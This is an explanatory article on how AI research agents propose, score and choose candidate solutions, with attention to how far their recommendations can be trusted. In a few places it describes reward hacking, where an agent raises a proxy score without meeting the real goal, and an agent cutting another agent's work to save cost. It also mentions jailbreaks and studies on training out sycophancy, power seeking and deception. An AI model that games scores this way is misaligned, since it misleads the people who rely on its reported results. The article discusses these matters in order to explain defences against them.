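# How AI agents generate, judge and choose their own ideas, and how far their choices can be trusted

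## What does it mean for an AI agent to propose, judge and choose its own solution?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a cycle with tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine until it finishes a task. Researchers and companies increasingly use agents to search for solutions to problems such as speeding up a program, improving a machine-learning model, proving a theorem or finding a hypothesis worth testing in a laboratory. The agent proposes many possible answers, called candidates, gets a score for each, and recommends the best one to a person. Whatever assigns the scores is called the evaluator. The person usually sees only one candidate and a short account of it, although the agent may have tried hundreds.

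How far that person should rely on the recommendation depends a good deal on the evaluator. A high score can come from a language model's opinion, a measurement, a mechanical proof check or a laboratory test, and these support very different conclusions.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a company has a program that sorts customers' letters into complaints and everything else, and asks an agent to improve it. (The figures in this example are invented.) Staff have labelled a thousand letters that were not used to train the program. The agent may use 500 of them to score its attempts, and the company withholds the other 500. The program initially sorts 430 of the agent's 500 letters correctly.

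The agent reads the code and writes down sixteen changes. It tests each one by editing the code, retraining the classifier and counting the correct answers. Two of the changes crash. Six lower the score, five leave it within two letters of the original, and three do clearly better, with 437, 439 and 446 correct answers. The best change averages the predictions of the old classifier with those of a second classifier built differently. The agent drops the other fifteen changes and recommends this one, reporting that accuracy has risen from 86 to 89 per cent.

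Real searches include similar steps. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) started from a simple text classifier with a log loss of 0.432. Log loss penalises confident wrong answers, so lower is better. The model Claude Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second classifier and averaging the two classifiers' predictions, which reduced the loss to 0.361.

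All sixteen changes above started from the same program, but many agents build each change on the last successful one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes one such agent. The agent reads a log of earlier experiments, records its motive and planned change, then runs the experiment and checks the main metric when the run ends. If the result beats the current best, the agent keeps the change as the new baseline. Otherwise, it reverts the change. The system runs one experiment at a time because parallel runs make it harder to tell which change caused which result.

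Now the company unlocks its 500 letters. The old program sorts 431 of them correctly and the new one 439, so the improvement is real but half as large as the agent reported. Nobody cheated, but the 446 was the highest of several scores that each contained some luck, and choosing the highest score favors luck as well as merit, an effect known as the winner's curse. The 446 is the selection score, which was used to decide which candidate to keep. The 439 is the held-out score, which comes from data that had no part in the choice, so it is the fairer guide to how the program will handle new letters of the same kind. It stays fair only if nobody uses it to choose between candidates. If the agent tried all sixteen changes on the locked letters as well and reported the best result, those letters would become a second selection set.

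*SoL-Pi* (2026), a system in which agents look for ways to make other agents cheaper to run, guards against this by freezing the candidate and the acceptance rule before the final test. A candidate that fails is rejected, and the test result is never used to guide the search.

Without such a check, an agent can mistake noise for an improvement. The evaluation organisation METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that verification showed the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to be random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

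### Three questions about trust

The question "Can it be trusted?" combines three questions the company might have: whether the new classifier is good, whether it is the best of the sixteen, and whether the agent's message about it is true.

The classifier makes 61 mistakes in the 500 locked letters. Whether that is good enough depends on what a misfiled complaint costs the company, which ranking the candidates cannot show. The classifier also may not be the best of the batch. The runner-up might have sorted 442 of the locked letters correctly, three more than the classifier did, and one of the changes that crashed might have scored highest if someone had fixed a typing error. Missing the best candidate often hardly matters, since a company with a good classifier loses little by not having a slightly better one. It matters more to a laboratory that can afford to synthesise only one of sixteen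 molecules.

The "89 per cent" in the agent's message is accurate as a selection score but misleading as a forecast. The message could have worse faults, such as describing an average of two classifiers when a bug had switched one of them off, or omitting that the agent tried sixteen changes. An agent can explain a useful candidate falsely or report a poor one accurately, so evidence on one of these points is not evidence on the others.

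### From The AI Scientist to self-running experiments

The best-known attempt to automate the whole sequence is The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete machine-learning papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university collaborators released a first version in 2024, and a full account appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, divide the work into four phases:

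- **Ideas.** A language model adds batches of ideas to a growing archive, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. In the version that starts from human-written code, the model also marks its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. A literature search then removes ideas too close to published work.
- **Experiments.** The system writes and runs code. The more open-ended version grows a tree of experiments, repairing some branches that crash and extending those that GPT-4o rates as most promising from their metrics, training behaviour and plots. At the end of each stage of experimentation a language model picks the result from which the next stage starts.
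- **Writing.** The system turns its notes and plots into a paper and searches for literature to cite.
- **Review.** An automated reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews and merges them into one verdict.

The process uses some measurements, but most of the choices depend on a language model's opinion. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the automated reviewer with real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent to have been in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66 per cent. This measure gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Human reviewers also reached 66 per cent in an earlier exercise on a different set of papers. But the automated reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the humans in their exercise. This leniency is a more damaging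 fault than excessive strictness would be, because the system is meant to pick out its own good work.

The team then submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. Only one of the three papers scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team judged that none met the standard of the main conference. People had also filtered the system's outputs at each stage, checking among other things that the code implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues rightly point out that the system would have produced the three papers without this filtering, though alongside others and at greater total cost. The experiment therefore showed that the system can produce a passable workshop paper, but it did not test whether the system would have chosen that paper from among its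 own outputs.

A second line of work skipped papers and searched directly for better programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) keep archives of programs with their measured scores and have a language model write variations on the good ones. AIDE, an agent for machine-learning engineering, keeps its attempts in a tree of scored solutions. *Rehearse* (2026) contrasts both designs with a simpler loop that became popular in 2026, which keeps one version of the code and a record of the edits it accepted or reverted.

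The researcher Andrej Karpathy made that loop famous in March 2026 as "autoresearch". *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training code of a small language model and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they cut training time by 11 per cent. This is better evidence than the original scores because the agent did not use the larger model to select the changes. Critics objected that automated machine learning (AutoML) had used loops of this kind for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Autoresearch therefore combines an old rule for keeping or discarding changes with a new way of proposing them.

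Larger runs followed within weeks. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents carried out 1,197 trials on three training tasks, and no person chose proposals or repaired failures during the search. The agents improved the three starting recipes by 0.81, 38.7 and 4.59 per cent. The tasks use different measures and started from different places, so the differences between these figures are weak evidence of where the agents were cleverest. According to the paper, this success requires that the environment control the metric, that each trial use limited resources, and that results come back soon enough to shape later proposals.

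### What a good score can establish

Those conditions describe only one kind of evaluator. The easiest kind to get is a model's opinion, usually from an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares candidates from their text. An LLM judge can assess anything that words or code can express, and it could rank the sixteen changes to the letter-sorter before anyone trained a classifier. A high rating shows only that the candidate looks promising to that model. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues found that even the forecasts of the best forecaster they tested, Claude Opus 5.5, explained only about half of the variation in how machine-learning ideas turned out. An opinion of that quality helps in deciding what to try first, but it is weak support for a final recommendation.

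Someone or something has to run a candidate to get a measured score. The new classifier sorted 446 letters correctly, but that does not establish that it achieves what the company wants, which is presumably that unhappy customers get an answer. The count of correct letters is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal, and a classifier might do well on it by picking up some quirk of the sample, such as a web form that most complainants happened to use. An agent may also raise a proxy without achieving what it was meant to measure, which is known as score gaming or reward hacking. *SoL-Pi* describes a defence for the case where one agent tries to make another cheaper to run and could do so by letting it do less of its job. The system accepts a saving only if every measure of capability stays within a tolerance fixed beforehand, and it keeps those measures out of the optimising agent's control.

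An exact checker is a program that decides mechanically whether a solution meets a formal specification. The standard example is Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. A proof that passes holds for every case its statement covers, however many attempts failed before it, so there is no need for held-out data to rule out a lucky pass. The checker cannot determine whether the formal statement captures what people meant or whether the result is worth having. Many problems cannot be checked this way at all. The letter-sorter is one, because nobody has a formal definition of a complaint.

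Finally, a candidate can be tested in the real world. The company could use the classifier for a month and count the misrouted complaints, or a chemist could make the proposed molecule and see whether it binds. Such a test comes closest to measuring what people care about, but it is slow and often expensive, it still relies on a limited sample, and its result may not hold under other conditions. A classifier that did well in a quiet month may do badly after a product recall. Since few candidates can be tested this way, a cheaper evaluator normally decides which ones are, and any good candidate it rejects never gets a real-world test.

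Public projects vary in how far they rely on programs or language models to decide what to accept. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) classifies 139 public code repositories for automated research as they stood on June 10, 2026. In 48 a program decides what to accept, in 33 a language model does, and 19 combine the two. The remaining 39 have no acceptance mechanism, but the collection includes libraries and reading lists as well as working agents, and the classification has no category for approval by a person.

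### Where agents stand in late 2026

In the leading laboratories, agents now carry out much of the research work, but people still make most of the choices. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise may come from staff changing which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

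Agents' judgement lags behind their ability to complete tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes needing substantial correction. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. Another employee claimed to still have a better sense than the models of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that the advantage would last.

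METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research and concluded, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), much of AI's contribution came from researchers using models as assistants, with people still in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research altogether, based on early evidence from an evaluation called InnovationEval.

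## How do agents come up with candidate ideas, and how new are the ideas?

An evaluator can only pick from the candidates it receives. If all sixteen changes to the letter-sorter had been versions of one idea, the winner would have been a version of that idea too, however good the scoring. Agents generate candidates by several methods, often in combination. Three large comparisons from 2026 found that the resulting ideas cover a narrower range than human ones.

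### From a reading list to a proposal

The simplest method is to give a language model some relevant papers and ask for a new idea. Most systems add steps around this request. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a typical system, which Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024 around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system searches an academic database for papers on a topic, and the model reads the best matches and writes many short seed ideas. To discard near-duplicates, the system converts each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The model then expands the remaining ideas into full proposals, compares them in pairs over five rounds to find the strongest, and checks them against published papers.

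Generating ideas in bulk soon brings diminishing returns. Si's team generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi cut the batch to 500 and got 138 distinct ones, which suggests that the other 3,500 ideas add only about 60.

In a different approach, the model drafts an idea, reads criticism of it and revises it. In The AI Scientist, the model criticises its own drafts. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) describes three more elaborate designs. ResearchAgent splits the work into finding a problem, designing a method and planning an experiment, and separate agents score each stage. In Agent Laboratory, agents with different roles discuss a proposal and refine it. Co-Scientist generates competing hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament and develops the winners further.

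In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a research agent proposes questions and a second model critiques them. The agent is instructed to record its first three questions and score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness. It then lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, looks for fields outside computer science where each one removes an obstacle, and writes at least twelve questions. It sends the best five to the critic without its ranking. Five complete runs produced 77 candidate questions. In every run, the critique changed how the agent measured or compared things in the study it chose.

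### Evolutionary search

When a candidate idea is a program that a computer can score automatically, an agent can improve it over many generations, as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), FunSearch changes short fragments of code to improve a single score, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite entire codebases and pursue several objectives at once.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle for generating candidate programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system puts programs from its archive into a prompt, and a language model writes a modified version. The system compiles and scores the new program, then adds it to the archive if it is correct and ranks high enough. Later prompts can then include it.

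An archive that kept only the top scorers would soon fill with near-copies of one program, and AlphaEvolve has two ways to prevent this. It can divide the programs into "islands", populations that develop mostly separately, so that an early leader on one does not take over the rest. It can also use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each type, so a mediocre short program survives as long as no better short program exists.

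People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions.

Simpler and more open systems have since caught up on some problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) drops the archive and the islands and uses a single script that keeps only the best program so far and calls a model once per iteration. It broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known circle packings, for $28.

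*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared with a random search on the same budget, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from evolution rather than from making many attempts.

For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary search frameworks on 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. The most common edit adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. The best program typically descended from the starting one in four to six steps, so most of the 100 iterations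 in a run explored branches that did not lead to it. A high score from evolutionary search is therefore weak evidence that the search found a new algorithm.

Some systems apply the same scheme to research ideas. *EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) groups the concepts of each discipline into clusters, swaps concepts between clusters, adds rare ones, and keeps the clusters that led to ideas a reviewer agent rated well. Its ideas scored 4.90 on a conference-style scale, against 4.68 for the next best system. But LLM judges also gave those scores, so the system may only have become better at producing ideas that such judges rate highly.

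### Trees and teams

Evolutionary search usually chooses which ideas to pursue by score alone. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) points out that it may therefore abandon a whole direction when a promising method fails because the training run became unstable. An agent that reads the training log can correct the settings and try again.

Tree search, which The AI Scientist uses for its experiments, can use diagnoses of earlier experiments to choose which one to repair or extend. The tree also keeps the alternatives, so the agent can return to an earlier branch when the current one stalls. However, learning from each diagnosis makes the search slower. *The Little Scientist* notes that such a search has to wait for one experiment to finish before it plans the next, while an evolutionary system can easily test many candidates in parallel.

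Running several agents at once recovers some of that time. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on one problem in separate computing environments. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to use.

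*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic, used teams of five Opus 4.8 agents. Each team tried to train one fault out of a small model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Before each experiment, an agent read the team's leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few methods and wrote up its first choice. When the researchers removed the forum and leaderboard from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement. This only hints that sharing helps, because scores from repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that.

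### Measuring how widely ideas spread

A forum spreads good ideas, but it may also draw every agent towards the same one. To track this, both studies had a Claude model sort the agents' ideas into families of methods, and then calculated the Shannon entropy of the result. If pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every idea belongs to one family and highest when the ideas are spread evenly. Raising 2 to the power H converts it into an equivalent number of equally used families, which is easier to picture. For nine agents with one idea each:

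| How the nine agents are spread | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of families |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Five in one family, four in another | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Eight in one family, one in another | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| All in one family | 0 | 1 |

The result depends on how broad the families are. "Data filtering" was one of the eleven families in the April study, so two quite different ways of filtering training data would count as the same idea.

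In that study, nine agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few families of ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Another nine, each given a different and deliberately vague direction at the start, stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference. The vagueness seems to have helped, since progress was much worse in preliminary runs where Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. That pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work.

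The August study seems to contradict this. Across ten faults, the diversity of the agents' ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score kept rising, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that breadth of exploration does not correlate with progress. The comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds because a running best score can never fall, so it will rise while diversity stays flat whether or not diversity helps. The scores had also reached about 80 per cent of their final values in the first quarter of the run, before the search had narrowed.

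A separate, more informative experiment in the same study compared three types of team, with seven runs of each, on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. One type received no human idea, another received one idea for all five agents to share, and the third received five different ideas. The five ideas widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three types were near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods in one family and one in another would give. The three types' scores did not differ clearly.

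The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The April directions kept the agents apart, while the August starting ideas kept them apart only briefly, so the August experiment does not show what lasting diversity would have achieved. The August agents were free to abandon their starting idea, and their leaderboard showed them which methods were winning. Convergence is not always bad, since a team that finds a better family of methods should move to it. On two of the ten faults, the agents switched to a different type of training after it began to score better.

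### Why ideas bunch together

The agents' ideas bunch together partly because of what the agents read. In the August study, 98 per cent of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known 2023 paper. Of the methods against power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers. People follow the literature too, and for deception the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without it.

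Separate runs also produce some of the same ideas. Two of Fujimura's development runs used the same model and almost the same instructions about where to look. Each produced 15 candidate questions without access to the other run, and seven of the questions matched.

Using different models may not make the ideas much more varied. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave two models from different companies the same earlier papers and measured how similar their ideas were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The two models' ideas scored 0.83 with each other, but 0.72 and 0.78 with the idea that human researchers had developed from those papers. Both models often proposed combining things. When Chen and colleagues reduced every idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34 per cent of the models' ideas and 2 per cent of the human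 ones. People more often proposed replacing a specific part of an existing method.

More reasoning made both tested models more likely to justify an idea by the need to connect separate lines of work. Turning on reasoning mode raised the share of ideas justified this way from 50 to 71 per cent for the small model Qwen3-8B. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 52 to 59 per cent.

Small changes in instructions can change what most of an agent's candidate ideas are about. When Fujimura welcomed "problems of the AI era" in the instructions, most candidates were about AI. When Fujimura dropped the restriction to computer science and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. In one earlier run, seven of 15 were about compression, storage or caching, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. Other parts of the set-up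 also changed between these runs, so they were not controlled tests.

Researchers can also require novelty directly. In two extra runs, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents train a method only if an LLM judge found it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. Some of that rise was built in, because the model that filtered the methods was also one of the three that scored their novelty. The filter did not lower the score the agents were optimising, but on a separate test of behaviour the more novel method did better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

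### How AI ideas compare with human ones

Human researchers follow fashions too, so judging whether agents' ideas are unusually similar requires a comparison with human ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan made this comparison in July 2026. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to extract each paper's main idea and identify four to eight earlier papers behind it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted all the ideas, including its own, into seven categories of motivation and seven of method.

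For motivation, the entropy of the human ideas was 93 per cent of the maximum, and that of the models' ideas ranged from 55 to 76 per cent. This is equivalent to people spreading their ideas evenly over about six of the seven categories in the table above, and the models over about three to four. The largest difference was again in the urge to connect separate bodies of work, which motivated 12 per cent of human ideas and 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas. The gap in methods was smaller.

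The models' preference for ideas that bridge papers remained when the team tried other prompts and replaced the abstracts with fuller summaries. This addresses the objection that asking for gaps across a handful of papers encourages such ideas. A harder problem to remove is that the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, while each model gave its first attempt.

Tang and Yang tested whether agent frameworks do better than a single prompt. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using a plain prompt and the four frameworks described earlier, each with five models. Every run started from five related papers, and the frameworks could search for more. AI ideas in the same area were more similar to each other than human papers were, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than later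 human papers that cited them (0.410).

This second measure varied with the framework. Ideas from the plain prompt were 0.265 away from the starting papers, while those from Agent Laboratory were 0.382 away, close to the human figure. Of the AI ideas, 90.4 per cent proposed a new method, but only 10.5 per cent asked a research question that was not in the starting papers. Four of the five models were fairly small, though the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest spread. The distances come from embeddings, which respond to wording as well as content, so the models' uniform writing style may explain part of the gap.

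For *IdeaTaste* (November 2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave agents built on six models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers that people published between January and August 2026. Human papers seldom match each other closely either, so the team used the rate at which they do as its baseline. The proposals matched the human papers at about 26 per cent of that rate in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. Making some of the groups of proposals up to 17 times larger improved the match only slightly.

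The agents came closer to people in the problems they chose than in the solutions they proposed. In the field of machine-learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, each given a topic, matched the problem of 1.8 per cent of the human papers and the approach of 0.1 per cent. Other human papers matched the problem of 28 per cent and the approach of 4 per cent.

Most of the proposals that matched no human paper were probably weaker ideas rather than good ones the field had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. The proposals averaged 39 out of 100 overall and the papers 49. The gap was widest in expected success, where proposals without a matching paper trailed the papers by 26 points and those with one trailed by 15.

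The papers had an advantage in this comparison because they described completed research, and the models were not the strongest of late 2026. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest ratings, so agreement with later research is a poor guide to the quality of a model's proposals.

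### Reuse of published work

An idea that stays close to the literature may be somebody else's. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents, presume plagiarism and look for the source. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel such work seemed. When Gupta and Pruthi's experts found a source, the researchers emailed its authors to confirm the match.

The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent. The figure was 36 per cent with the cases where no author could be reached. Of the confirmed cases, seven documents followed an earlier method step by step, and five took a significant part of their method from two or three papers. The documents did not acknowledge these sources. The researchers had included ten papers by the original AI Scientist because its makers had presented them as examples of its work, and three of these were among the confirmed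 cases.

The documents that copied most closely had all passed an automatic search for similar papers. In the pipeline described earlier, that search removes only about 1 per cent of proposals, so passing it is weak evidence of originality.

All 50 documents came from AI systems, so the study cannot show how often equally suspicious experts would find borrowing in human proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now more than two years old, wrote the 36 documents generated for the study, and the rate of borrowing could be quite different for current agents. How much borrowing matters depends on the purpose. The company with the letter-sorter loses nothing if its improvement comes from an old paper, but a scientist who publishes a borrowed idea as new takes credit that belongs to someone else.

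### Results that were not in the literature

Novelty is easier to test in mathematics, because a construction that beats the best known one cannot be a copy of it. The ten circle packings pass this test, as do the results in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). The search used an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve to study how many ones fit into a grid of zeros and ones that must avoid certain patterns. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports more new constructions from AlphaEvolve itself. The technique behind such a result may be less original than the result, since Pelleriti and colleagues found that a search can raise its score a long way by adjusting an existing program.

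Agents have also found methods that experts would probably have passed over. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the team describes as alien, checks how well each label from a weak model fits the way a strong model already groups similar texts, then trains the strong model only on the better-fitting half of the examples. This closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between training on the weak model's labels and training on correct ones. The researchers could still follow how such methods worked, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

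## How do agents score their candidates and pick one?

A method that experts would have passed over is useful only if the agent picks it out from its other proposals. For this it needs a scoring method, which gives each candidate a number or a rank, and a choice rule, which turns the scores into a decision about what to keep. Many systems combine several of each. For example, an agent may use a score that is quick to compute to choose which candidates to run, then use the measured results to choose which to recommend.

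### Marking candidates one at a time

The simplest scoring method uses a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what each mark means. An LLM judge reads one candidate and marks it on each criterion, and a program adds up the marks, often with weights. For the letter-sorter, the judge could mark each of the sixteen changes from 1 to 5 for expected gain, ease of implementation and risk of breaking something. This takes sixteen calls to the model. Since the judge compares each change with a fixed description, marks given on different days should be comparable.

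Scores often bunch together. In *BioDisco* (2025), which describes a system that generates biomedical hypotheses, a language model scored three versions of the system on four criteria. On one criterion, the averages were 3.00, 3.00 and 2.99, too close to help rank the versions.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

A judge that only has to pick the better of two candidates doesn't need a stable standard for what earns a given score. *EvoScientist* (2026), which describes a multi-agent research system, gives this as the reason for ranking ideas in a tournament. Pairwise comparisons can produce a stable order even when individual judgements are noisy.

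A judge may still favour whichever candidate it reads first. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) deals with this by having the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. A round robin, which compares every candidate with every other, takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n candidates. That is 120 for the sixteen changes and 4,950 for a hundred candidates. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these totals.

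A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, needs far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. In the first round the program pairs candidates at random, and each winner gets a point. In later rounds it pairs candidates with similar scores that have not yet met. With sixteen candidates, four rounds take 32 comparisons and leave one candidate with four wins, four with three, six with two, four with one and one with none. No candidate is eliminated, so a good one can recover from a bad verdict if the tournament runs a little longer. Chenglei Si's idea generator ran its five rounds of comparisons this way.

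Elo ratings, also from chess, take account of the opponent's strength. If candidates A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When there are no draws, this is A's estimated chance of winning. After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one match can move a rating. Suppose a new change to the letter-sorter enters at 1200 and meets one with a rating of 1400, with K set to 32. The newcomer's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If the judge prefers the newcomer, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24) = 24 points and moves to 1224, while its opponent drops to 1376. If the newcomer loses, as the ratings predict, only 8 points change hands.

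New candidates can join an Elo tournament at any time, but the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. It gives each candidate i a strength βᵢ and finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, assuming that

log odds(i beats j) = βᵢ − βⱼ

Elo's expected score follows the same curve in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *BioDisco* adds a constant to the right-hand side to account for any advantage from the order of presentation.

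### Predicting and measuring results

Marks and comparisons are usually based on a model's reading of a candidate's description. An agent that has already run many candidates can instead train a predictor on their results. It converts each past candidate into numbers, such as an embedding of its description or a list of its settings, and fits a statistical model to predict the measured score from those numbers. The predictor can then score thousands of new proposals with very little computation. The agent runs the most promising ones and adds their results to the training data. The predictions are least reliable for candidates unlike any the agent has tried, which is a problem when the aim is to find something original.

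The most direct way to score a candidate is to run it and measure the result. Because this takes a lot of computing, some systems measure in stages. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. It ranks its ideas by a novelty score and tests the top few on a small part of the benchmark, alongside its own reproduction of the published method. It then runs the full benchmark only on ideas that beat the reproduction.

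For a physical problem, a computed score may be only the first stage of judging a candidate. AlphaEvolve can search for new materials, but Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes its top-scoring materials as "leads, not final results", because a chemist still has to make a promising catalyst and measure it.

### Turning scores into a choice

The simplest selection rule is best of N, where the agent generates N candidates, scores them all and picks the one with the highest score. The company's agent did this with its sixteen changes. An agent can run all N in parallel, but it can't use the results from one to improve another.

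Keep-if-better is the rule behind the Karpathy loop, where a change stays only if it raises the score. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, in which several workers apply this rule in parallel. A worker replaces its best program only with a correct one that has a strictly higher score. The system separately checks attempts against a rubric, which includes whether the code implements the hypothesis, so a program can become the worker's best without passing the rubric for the idea that led to it. At the end, the system takes the best correct program from all the workers, which is best of N again. Keep-if-better also lets lucky measurements accumulate, because a score that is too high by chance stays until something beats it.

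Best-first tree search keeps lower-scoring versions so that the agent can return to them. The agent maintains a queue of scored versions that it has not yet extended. It takes the highest-scoring one, generates several variations of it, scores them and adds them to the queue. Suppose the first two variations of the letter-sorter score 439 and 437. The agent extends the 439, but the new variations score only 434 and 436. The 437 is now the best version in the queue, so the agent extends it next. Keep-if-better would have discarded the 437 and gone on editing the 439.

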